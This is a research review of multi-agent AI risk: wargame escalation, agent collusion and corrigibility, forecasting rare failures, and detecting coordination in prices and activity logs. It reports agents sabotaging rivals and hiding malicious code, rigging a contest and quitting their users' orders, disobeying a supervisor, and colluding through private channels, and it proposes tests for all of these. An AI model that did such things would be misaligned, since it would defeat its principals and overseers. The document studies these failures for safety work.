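Conflict can also break out between allies. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. All eight became more aggressive when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. When English prompts instead stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, escalation fell back almost to its usual level. A few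 sentences of background made a large difference to how the models behaved, as with the instructions to pricing agents. The United States acquired the island peacefully in only 1.9% of the games.

Comparisons with people give mixed results. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive. *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, by Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), compared six newer models with groups of American students who had played the same simulations in their courses. Students and models both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the students ranked about in the middle of the models in severity.

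Solopova and colleagues also found that the models agreed with the students less as the crisis went on. The models chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Part of this drop occurred because the first round included a wildfire simulation, which had no second round and was the scenario on which models and students agreed most.

Measuring the force of an action also leaves out who gets hurt. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with three older models and recorded their targets. All three attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.5 such strikes per simulation, and Google's Gemini-2.5 chose 0.9. The models also accepted more civilian harm later in a conflict than at the start.

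### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic tested what agents do when their orders cannot all be carried out, using a software task rather than a military one. Three copies of a Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the other two. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model.

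The agents soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. They repeatedly shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised malicious code as someone else's. Opus 4.6 planned to have its own version identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's defences would leave it alone.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; two of the three agents gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or the run never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were won by force or never settled, but 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

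However, Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating, so the more capable models were not simply more peaceful. Looking only at how each run ended would miss the period when one agent had full control. In a military network, a few minutes of such control could do lasting damage.

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to settle the matter, which is probably what their users would have wanted. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust reasoned about how to choose a test that looked neutral but Rust would probably win. The losers accepted the result and stopped following their users' instructions.

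It is debatable whether the agents wronged those users, since at most one of the three could get what they had asked for, and a contest is a better way to decide than sabotage. The problem is that the agents settled a conflict between their users without asking them, under rules that one agent had tried to bias. If agents serving two hostile commanders did the same, they would be making an unauthorised truce. The experiment does not show that military agents would do this, because all three agents were copies of one model, which may make agreement easier, and no one had told them to treat each other as enemies.

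### From simulated leaders to real commanders

Payne's 21 games are enough to reveal a change as large as GPT-5.2's under deadlines, but too few to measure rare events. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war in its 14 games, but a model that reached it in one game in ten would still have a 23% chance of avoiding it in all 14. The companies have also replaced the models Payne tested, and Anthropic's results show how much behaviour can change from one version to the next.

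The rules matter even more than the number of games. In Payne's simulation, a state can win by destroying its enemy's cities, and the prompt for Chupilkin's agents describes a successful surprise attack as the best possible outcome. Models that follow such rules may be playing the game well rather than showing how they would advise a government. Rerunning Payne's games with a rule that both sides lose in a nuclear war would help separate these two explanations.

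Wording also affects models' decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites other researchers who found that models decided differently when they reworded a crisis prompt or just ran it again. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models the same fictional crisis in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the question was a move in an academic game. The same model might therefore seem cautious in a safety test and aggressive in a wargame. League and Dawson ran their own wargame with AI players, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that the source of AI escalation is still unknown.

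Real military AI agents also advise people instead of leading states. A commander can reject bad advice, so simulations without a commander may overstate the danger. But an adviser can still do harm by leaving out an option. If a planning agent is asked for three options and never includes a concession, a hurried commander may not think of one. Payne's result about concessions may therefore matter more for advice than the rare choice of all-out war. Testers can easily check for this omission by asking the agent for options in simulated crises and counting how often it includes a way to back down.

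Some exercises already put people and AI on opposite sides. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO participants played against an AI-run Russia in an Arctic crisis, and the organisers found that the AI could put real pressure on human decision-makers. Including people makes the exercise more realistic in one way, but they did not act as commanders relying on the AI's advice.

In the games by Payne, Chupilkin, and Adl and Williams, a single agent represents a whole government or alliance, so no staff of agents could mislead a commander. Opposing agents also have no private channel for arranging a truce. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes the closest evidence about misled commanders, a study in which simulated agents used deception without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The study shows that an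 agent may disobey, but not that several agents would cover for one another.

### A proposed test for misled commanders

The following two tests are proposals. In the first, three agents form a planning staff. One summarises reports, one drafts a plan and one checks it. All three receive the same 20 reports, one of which shows that the most attractive plan will fail. A human officer plays the commander and sees only what the staff submits.

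The testers vary two things. In half of the runs, the agents' instructions say that headquarters judges the staff by how many of its plans the commander approves, which gives them a reason to hide the bad report. In half of each group, the agents can send messages and share a folder that the commander does not see, and in the other half each agent submits its work separately. The testers then count how often the report fails to reach the commander. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

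| Runs in which the report did not reach the commander | No reason to hide it | A reason to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work separately | 20% | 30% |
| Agents can communicate | 25% | 60% |

Having a reason to hide the report makes the agents 10 percentage points more likely to hide it when they work separately and 35 points more likely when they can communicate. The 25-point difference is a sign of coordination. Testers could then read the messages from the runs with communication to see how the agents coordinated.

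The runs in which agents have no reason to hide anything are essential, because groups of agents often lose important facts by accident, and without a baseline a tester could easily mistake this for a conspiracy. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts that pointed to the right one were split between them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

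To measure the harm to the commander, the testers write down the commander's priorities beforehand and score every possible decision against them. The commander decides after reading the staff's version of the reports, while a second officer decides after reading all 20. The harm is how much lower the commander's decision scores than the second officer's.

### A proposed test for unauthorised truces

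In the second test, two agents built on different companies' models direct patrols for opposing commanders. Each commander wants to find the other's supply routes and lose few vehicles. The agents can keep losses low by keeping their patrols apart and reporting that they found nothing. The testers compare runs in which the agents cannot message each other, share a hotline that both commanders can read, or have a private channel.

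Agents whose patrols avoid each other may be keeping a truce, or both may simply be cautious. To find out which, the testers replace one agent with a recording of its moves from a different run. If the other agent avoids the recording just as much, its caution does not depend on how its rival responds. The testers can also use Tran and Yu's method from markets and force one agent's patrol into the other's area. An agent that was keeping a truce should react to the breach, for example by sending its own patrols into its rival's area.

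The testers score the result for each commander separately and compare it with the runs that had no channel.

| Effect of the channel on one commander | Effect on the other | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Worse off | Worse off | The agents served themselves or their assigned targets at both commanders' expense |
| Better off | Worse off | One agent deceived the other, or one agent betrayed its commander |
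| Better off | Better off | The agents found a bargain that both commanders might have approved, but neither did |

Evaluators should score harm to civilians separately, because a truce that defeats both commanders' plans could still save lives. They should also record whether the agents told their commanders about the truce, since commanders can reject a truce they know about.

Both tests need far more runs than Payne's 21 games. Testers need about 200 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in an outcome's frequency from 10% to 20%. For the planning-staff test, that means 800 decisions by officers. A cheaper version could use a language model as the commander in most runs and human officers in a sample of runs, to check that people respond to the staff's advice as the model does.

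## Forecasting coordination from test results

Developers mostly test agents one at a time. According to Anderson, by August 2026 the safety reports that companies publish with new models had covered only two sets of multi-agent tests: some basic capability tests of Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena. Forecasts of how a thousand agents will behave together therefore usually start from how each behaves alone.

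### Safe agents in an unsafe group

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that two agents can each be corrigible alone but not together. In the original off-switch game, a single agent can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Waiting helps because the agent doesn't know how much good or harm the action would do, while the person does and will usually block a harmful action. But people make mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough expects to do better by not waiting.

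Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person is. The agent then waits whenever |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues apply this to two agents that each control an advertising campaign under the same marketing manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the result is a weighted average of the two. For each combination, the table gives agent 1's expected value, then agent 2's.

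| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 cancels | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 cancels, agent 1 does better by asking (0.49) than by launching (0.48), so it would pass a test on its own, as would agent 2. But if both ask, agent 1 can do better by launching (0.41 instead of 0.39), because asking lets the manager run only the other campaign. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too. Both therefore launch without approval, although each would have expected about 0.4 if both had asked.

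In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each side gets 6. If both act without approval, each gets 3. If only one acts, its side gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by matching the other's choice. With these invented payoffs, a system should act once it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Testers who want to know whether a military agent will wait therefore have to vary what it believes about its opponent.

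Corrigibility carries over to the group when the value of acting together is exactly the sum of the separate values, but it is not guaranteed otherwise. An agent that expects 0.4 from its action waits when alone, but not if acting together adds 0.15, because 0.55 is over the limit. Agrawal and colleagues call such failures the norm, which is somewhat overstated because an agent that expected 0.1 would still wait with the same bonus. Their analysis covers agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, and calculate far more precisely than language models do.

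Experiments with language models have also found a gap between individuals and groups. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents built on the same model on 12 business tasks. In ten tasks the organisation was a consultancy advising a client, for example on how a bank could raise its profits, and in two it was a software team. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations served the business goal better than the single agents but behaved less ethically. People who rated 74 consultancy proposals without knowing their origin gave the single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 and the organisations 0.38. Single agents refused more often, but that explained only about a fifth of the gap in the automated scores.

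The organisations split each task into narrow parts, and agents working on one part tended to ignore the ethics of the whole task. When an agent raised a concern, other agents stopped emailing that agent. In one software run, an agent devised a way to maximise misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had designed a more balanced method but approved the plan. These failures didn't require a secret agreement between agents, so a test only for collusion would miss them.

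The gap also varies too much for forecasters to correct with a fixed margin. With Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working in an organisation fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 in a news recommendation task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap in two OpenAI models. Better training of individual agents can therefore protect a group, but forecasters have to test the group to find out whether it has.

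### From clean tests to a thousand agents

Suppose an agent takes 3,000 independent tests and never tries to coordinate with others. If its true rate of trying were 1 in 1,000, it would have about a 5% chance of this result, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on its rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. When an agent never tries to coordinate in any test, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

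That bound gives little assurance about a large group. If 1,200 independent agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or 70%. Getting this below 1% would require each agent's rate to be under about 1 in 120,000, and showing that would take about 360,000 clean tests.

The tests also have to be independent. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and whether the agent misbehaves depends on the scenario rather than on chance, they have only 30 independent tests. Even if the agent never misbehaves in these tests, up to about 10% of all such scenarios could still make it misbehave.

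Agents in a group are also not independent of each other. The next table illustrates this with invented rates and is not a forecast. Every row has 1,200 agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving on its own. The last row assumes that if any agent starts misbehaving, 90% of the group joins in, which is roughly the share of established message-board users that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

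| How the agents are linked | Chance of at least one case | Expected participants |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 11% | 0.12 |
| One shared trigger makes all of them fail together | 0.01% | 0.12 |
| Any start draws in 90% of the group | 11% | 122 |

In correlated failure, a shared trigger makes trouble rarer but much larger, while the expected number of participants stays the same. Recruitment multiplies the expected number about a thousandfold, to 122. That average is misleading, because nothing happens in 89% of deployments and about 1,080 agents take part in the other 11%.

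The result depends heavily on the 90%, which single-agent tests cannot measure. If a start drew in only 10% of the group, the expected number would be about 14. Testers can estimate recruitment by counting how many others each participant recruits on average. If this average, R, is below 1, one start leads to about 1/(1 − R) participants in total, or 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the behaviour can spread through most of the group.

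Testing whole groups would take no more agents than the single-agent tests, since 360,000 agents are enough for about 300 runs with 1,200 agents each. If coordination started in none of those runs, that would put the chance of it starting below 1% per run. Group runs would also show what happens if coordination does start.

### How alike agents are, and how willing

Copies of one model make very similar choices. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started the same task at the same moment, and 18 of them gave a branch of their code the same name. Two agents picked at random therefore had at least a 35% chance of having chosen the same name. When Anthropic asked another group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images) or a compiler. In separate runs of a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's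 Last Commission".

Agents that make similar choices can overload a shared resource even if each choice is reasonable on its own. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a computer system with limited capacity, and the agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Agents in real use will probably be less alike than those tested, as Anthropic expects, because they will have different instructions and histories and won't all be Claude. Agreeing on a name is also a poor guide to whether agents would break the same rule. Testers could measure this by putting many copies of an agent in each of several tempting situations and checking whether the violations cluster in a few of those situations.

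Willingness to collude varies with both the model and the wording. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered 12 models a secret advantage in two games, one about bluffing at cards and one about sharing an orchard. The advantage was either a private channel to one partner or a strategic hint for the pair. They told the models openly that the advantage was unfair to the other players. Ten models accepted both kinds of advantage at least 98% of the time, while the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

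Both models that had refused began accepting when the offer no longer mentioned unfairness. Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted under neutral wording. A forecast based only on the refusals would have been badly wrong about what these models do when nobody points out the harm.

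An accepted offer does not always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but it chose Claude as its partner in 97% of cases and Claude refused, so only 3% of the offers produced an alliance. A refusal like this stops a pact between two agents, but in a group of 1,200 the agent that proposed the pact can ask another agent.

Agents that formed alliances used them. Zeng and Rudzicz let four small models continue playing. When partners had a private channel, the rate at which they challenged other players' claims fell from 98% to 31%, and their scores roughly tripled.

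### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts failures even when tests have produced none, by estimating how close a model comes to them. For each prompt, it estimates the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that looks safe after a few tries can still have a p of 1 in 10,000.

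The method converts each p to a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the method fits a line to the top ten and extends it. On that line, every tenfold increase in prompts divides the worst prompt's −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a p of 1 in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has halved from 8 to 4, so the forecast is 1 in 100 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 10 for the worst of 100,000.

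Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. They also tested misaligned actions, such as avoiding shutdown, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under many different standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one, the error was 0.14. They caution that a model may behave differently when it isn't choosing from a list.

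*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later applied the method to toxic prompts from real users, scoring each prompt by the chance that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the test prompts include the kinds that cause the worst failures in use. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model until its failures become predictable, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

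Groups of agents break the second assumption almost by definition. An agent tested alone never reads a plea for help from another agent, so no number of single-agent prompts will show how it responds to one. A version for groups would need at least three changes:

- Each data point would be a whole group in a particular situation, replayed many times, instead of a prompt.
- The score would have to register near misses, such as an agent that drafts a message to others and deletes it, or a proposal that only one agent takes up.
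- The groups would need to be as large as those in use, or testers would have to show how the score changes with size. Going from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 is a different kind of step from going from 10 agents to 1,000.

Another approach is to make the rare event more common. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights until it produces the event often, then weight each result by how likely the unaltered model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For some events rarer than one in ten million, this was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But they used one small model at a time and a fixed prompt. The method multiplies together a ratio for every word the model writes, so small errors build up over long texts, and they would build up far more with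 a thousand agents writing for days.

### Would more capable systems stay divided?

Forecasts for future systems depend on whether people can play AI systems off against one another, which has long been disputed. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report and again in 2022 that they can. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of the report, he asks when collusion would be a losing strategy even for a very capable and selfish system. His answer is to use many systems that differ in training, knowledge and role, limit what they can say to one another, and have them check each other's work. A system that lies then has to count on all the others telling the same lie without having agreed on it.

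Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this kind of approach in 2022, arguing that it stops working once the systems can reason about each other's code well enough to know who will keep a bargain. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) summarises the worry that the systems might check and balance one another but still treat humans as an unchecked government would treat its citizens. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* argues that systems with different goals could ally against people even without reading each other's code.

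Anderson warns of large correlated failures, or "sudden turns", which can happen without agents making bargains or being very intelligent. He also expects groups that go wrong to drift towards more ambitious goals, because an agent with a modest goal needs less help and has less reason to recruit others.

Drexler is right that differences between systems can hinder coordination. Claude's refusals blocked most of the alliances that GPT-4.1 proposed, and some mixtures of pricing models colluded less than single models did. But his conditions rarely hold today. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one model, and they found a channel that nobody had meant to give them. Ten of the 12 models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested would have joined a pact they recognized as unfair. Drexler's argument describes a system that someone could build, so it gives little reason for optimism about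 systems that don't meet his conditions.

No experiment has yet tested Yudkowsky's mechanism, because current agents cannot verify each other's intentions by reading each other's code. They rely on messages, signatures and promises, and they break some of their promises. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, undercut the minimum price it had suggested. Still, the newest models are better at making peace with each other, as the truces between Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents showed. Those agents, however, were all copies of one model. The same trend among models from different companies with opposed goals would support Yudkowsky's view, especially if it continued when testers rewarded agents for exposing a pact.

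Anderson's sudden turn most closely matches what has already happened, since hundreds of agents joined the Hugging Face attack soon after one found a way in. His claim about ambition has less support because, as he acknowledges, the group's aim stayed modest. He also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to limit. For systems like today's, a forecaster should give most weight to sudden turns among copies. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason not to assume that a defence based on rivalry will keep working as the systems improve.

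Anderson gives no probability for any of this, and past incidents are a poor basis for estimating one because companies decide which to disclose. A useful forecasting question needs a threshold and someone to judge whether it has been met. One example is whether a developer or government body will report before the end of 2027 that at least 100 agents took part in an action their principals had forbidden.

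### Early indicators

Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use to measure how close it is to a failure. The other indicators below are proposals based on the experiments and incidents so far.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Reading that should raise the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Replay the riskiest recent situations many times | It grows faster than the fitted line |
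| Search for peers | Give agents impossible tasks and a shared folder, and count those that leave messages | A higher share than in the previous model version |
| Recruitment, R | Plant one agent that proposes breaking a rule, and count who joins and through whom | R close to 1 or above it |
| Willingness under neutral wording | Offer a secret channel without calling it unfair | Acceptance far above that for the openly unfair offer |
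| Gap between group and individual | Give one agent and a team the same task | The team breaks rules that the single agent keeps |
| Clustering | Compare many copies across many situations | Violations by nearly all copies in a few situations |
| Reports to humans | Give agents a simple way to raise an alarm | No reports, even from agents that refuse to join |

The chance that a participant will report a scheme could considerably lower the forecast probability of successful coordination. If each participant had just a 1% chance of alerting a person, independently of the others, there would be a 63% chance that at least one in a group of 100 would do so. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and none raised an alarm, so their decisions to stay silent were probably not independent.

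Measuring recruitment is the most likely way to change the forecast, and it is fairly easy to do because testers supply the rare first step themselves. If they planted a rule-breaking agent in each of 60 full-sized groups and the idea never spread, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a start spreads would be about 5%. Using that bound, the expected number of participants in the illustration with 1,200 agents would fall from 122 to about 6, without any more tests of whether an agent starts trouble on its own. If the idea spread in most of the 60 groups, the estimate would remain 122, and thousands more tests in which single agents started no trouble would offer little reassurance.

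## Detecting coordination from prices and activity logs

Once agents are in use, the people trying to spot coordination are often outsiders. A competition authority can see the prices at two petrol stations, and a website's owner can see who edited which page and when. Neither can read the agents' instructions or reasoning, so they have to detect coordination from behaviour alone.

Any detection method will flag some honest cases and miss some real ones. Its false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases it flags, and its recall is the share of real cases it flags. Suppose an authority screens 1,000 local petrol markets, and the stations collude in 40 of them.

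| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding markets | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Honest markets | 48 | 912 | 960 |

The screen flags 30 of the 40 markets with collusion (75% recall) and 48 of the 960 without it (a 5% false-alarm rate). Only 30 of the 78 flagged markets (38%) are colluding, because markets without collusion are much more common. If stations colluded in only 4 of the 1,000 markets, about 6% of the flags would be correct at the same rates. An authority can use a screen like this to decide where to look, but it is poor evidence against any particular seller.

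### Three patterns in prices

Competition authorities screen for price patterns that cartels tend to produce. Each pattern also has innocent causes.

| Pattern | Why collusion can produce it | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Prices stay steady while costs move | A fixed price is easy to agree on, and any cut stands out | Long supply contracts; sellers that rarely update their prices |
| Prices suddenly move to a new level and stay there | A cartel has formed or collapsed | A new competitor, a tax change, a change in what sellers know |
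| A seller quickly matches its rival's cuts | Matching makes a cut unprofitable | Ordinary competition, price-match guarantees, a cost change that affects both |

Sudden price shifts are easy to misread as changes in collusion. In California, prices at existing petrol stations fell by 2.7 cents as soon as a new station opened nearby, and stayed lower, according to *The Effects of Competition in the Retail Gasoline Industry*. From prices alone, someone might conclude that a cartel had broken up. Margins can also rise without an agreement. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studies a petrol market in which one firm lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement. Competition softened because the firm, without knowing its rivals' prices, was in effect committed to its own.

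Price matching is also ambiguous evidence of coordination. Tran and Yu's audit showed that even a seller that cares only about today's profit lowers its price somewhat when a rival does. Shell has had a price-match guarantee in Germany since 2015, so some matching there is company policy.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

In the main field study of pricing software, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used price data from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a government unit in real time. The software spread from 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it, so Assad and colleagues had to infer even which stations were using it.

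The economists therefore looked for changes in behaviour. Their 2020 working paper tracked how often each station changed its price in a day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival's change. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as having adopted the software if at least two of these shifts came within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the shifts fell in mid-2017, which is consistent with when the software arrived. Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), report that the final version dropped the size of price changes, added reactions to oil prices and local weather, and classified about 20% of stations as adopters.

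Stations that buy software may have better managers or face different local conditions, so comparing them with other stations could mislead. Assad and colleagues instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's decision to support the software should have little to do with conditions at any one station.

In the working paper, stations with no competitor in their postcode earned no more after adopting. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted, by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%. The published version finds the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only after all three adopted. The size of the increase is less certain. Clark and Ershov put it at almost 40% for two- and three-station markets, while MSI (2024), a marketing research institute that hosted a talk by Ershov, gives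 30%.

Several details point towards tacit collusion. If the software merely predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn. Once both had adopted, a station was also more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of its own. The method partly produces this last finding, because a faster reaction to rivals was one of the signs used to identify adopters. But stations did not become more likely to follow a rival's price increase, and the method does not explain why they responded differently to cuts and increases.

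The study measures an average over many markets, so it cannot show that any particular pair of stations colluded. The economists also could not see whether competing stations had bought the same pricing software. If they had, the supplier's software might have been setting both prices, which calls for a different remedy than two separate programs that learned to react to each other. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities conduct a census of the software in use.

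### Coordination that a single record cannot reveal

Tests that examine one seller or bidder at a time can miss coordination completely. Suppose two bidders in an auction each bid between €0 and €100, with every amount equally likely. Each bidder's own bids have the same distribution whether the two bid independently or always bid the same amount, so testing each bidder separately can't distinguish the two cases. But the higher bid averages €66.67 when they bid independently and €50 when they always match, so the auction's seller loses a quarter of its revenue when they match.

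*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that a test of one bidder's record flags bidders colluding in this way at the same rate as honest bidders, however much data it has. The proof requires the bidders to coordinate on a fresh signal in every round, because a signal that carried over between rounds would leave a pattern in each bidder's record.

Comparing two bidders' records would expose the match, and competition authorities commonly check bids for correlation. But honest bids can be strongly correlated too. Xu and colleagues analysed 24 days of Ethereum blockchain auctions with 39 bidders. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, a screen could flag only pairs whose correlation exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.81 depending on how the researchers cleaned the data. A longer record would not lower this threshold, because the correlation between honest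 bidders is real and not due to a small sample. Some pairs may be a single company lawfully bidding under two names.

The same researchers had agents built on 20 language models bid in simulated auctions. After they accounted for the information all the agents could see, two agents built on the same model still had a correlation of 0.053, while agents built on different models had almost none. This mild form of correlated failure is far too weak for a screen with a threshold of 0.50 to detect.

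Another kind of audit checks whether a seller could have earned more by consistently replacing one price with another, such as charging €1.70 whenever it charged €1.80. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a formula for how many rounds of data this audit needs. The number roughly quadruples if the loss to be detected is half as large. It also roughly quadruples if the seller tries its less usual prices half as often, because the record then contains less evidence of what those prices would have earned. A cartel that holds one price for months therefore leaves an especially uninformative record.

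An authority can learn more if firms let it test a fixed copy of their pricing programs. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose recording what each program would charge after every possible combination of last-round prices, then mapping where each combination leads. Most combinations lead straight to the usual price when sellers compete, but when they collude, many lead first to a low punishment price and then back to the high one. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, three features of these maps correlated with the collusion index at 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value. The authority does not need to know costs or demand.

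The map can still miss a cartel whose punishment for cheating never ends, because most combinations then lead to the competitive price and stay there. In the small game that Eschenbaum and Meylahn used to develop the method, 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive contained such a threat. The method also works best on simple programs. A language model that reads 100 rounds of prices can face far too many situations to map, so forcing a price cut and watching the response is more practical.

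### Shuffling the names

An activity log has no competitive price to serve as a benchmark. A permutation test creates a benchmark from the log itself:

1. Choose pairs of actions that might reflect coordination, such as two edits to the same page within 24 hours, without looking at who made them.
2. Count the pairs made by two different agents.
3. Shuffle the agents' names across all the actions, leaving the pages and times as they were, and count again.
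4. Repeat this thousands of times, and see how often the shuffled count is at least as extreme as the real one.

Suppose agent A makes three edits to one page and agent B makes three to another. Six pairs of edits share a page, and none of those pairs involves both agents. If we shuffle the agents' names across the six edits, the number of same-page pairs involving both agents is 0 in 10% of the arrangements and 4 in the other 90%. The observed count of 0 is therefore weak evidence that each agent keeps to its own page, since chance would produce it one time in ten.

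Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, applied this test to the logs of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. The first analysis was flawed because the program had discarded every pair made by a single agent before running the test. It did this because the same code also drew a network of links between different agents. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were therefore by different agents, while any shuffle that put one name on both halves of a pair scored below 100%. None of the 2,000 shuffles matched the real logs, which seemed to show overwhelming coordination, but the test would have found coordination in almost any log. Murtuza noticed the mistake only because the number of pairs by different agents was identical to the total number of pairs.

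For the corrected test, Murtuza chose the pairs without looking at the names, and left out the busiest general pages and agents with fewer than five edits. Different agents made 24,052 of the 27,162 remaining pairs, or 89%. This share isn't evidence of coordination, because shuffling the names produced an even higher one. Agents returned to pages they had just edited more often than chance would predict, mostly to build up long lists of links.

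Yet 4,320 revisions, or 31.6% of the full log, contained words the agents used to relay information, such as "relay", "cohort" and "confirmed". Both findings can be true because the log records who edits a page but not who reads it. If an agent edits a page five times in an hour and leaves an answer there that dozens of others read, the log will contain ten pairs of edits by the same agent and no record of the readers.

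The test also had little chance of detecting coordination between agents. It included 606 agents, and if all had been equally active, about 99.8% of shuffled pairs would have been by different agents. Coordination could hardly have pushed the real share above that. A better test might shift each agent's whole series of edits to a different time, which would keep the agent's bursts of editing intact but break any link to what other agents were doing.

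Murtuza checked 132 of the flagged revisions behind the 31.6% figure and found a strong relay term in every one, which suggests few false alarms. The check is weak evidence about recall, since agents could have passed on information in other words. An earlier version of the search, which used ordinary words such as "message" and "reply", found only 33 revisions.

Other mistakes in the first analysis made it miss behaviour that had occurred. Murtuza had given each revision only one label and tested the broadest category early, so the analysis counted no instances of four rarer kinds of behaviour. Allowing several labels per revision partly fixed this. The program had also removed the least active agents too soon, which hid pages that only they had edited. In addition, one file listed a page as "--help" and another listed it as "dse/--help", so the program matched none of the 5,217 deletions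 to the page's history. With the page names corrected, it matched 3,969. The log then showed that edits under 53 names had restored material that the wiki's moderator had deleted.

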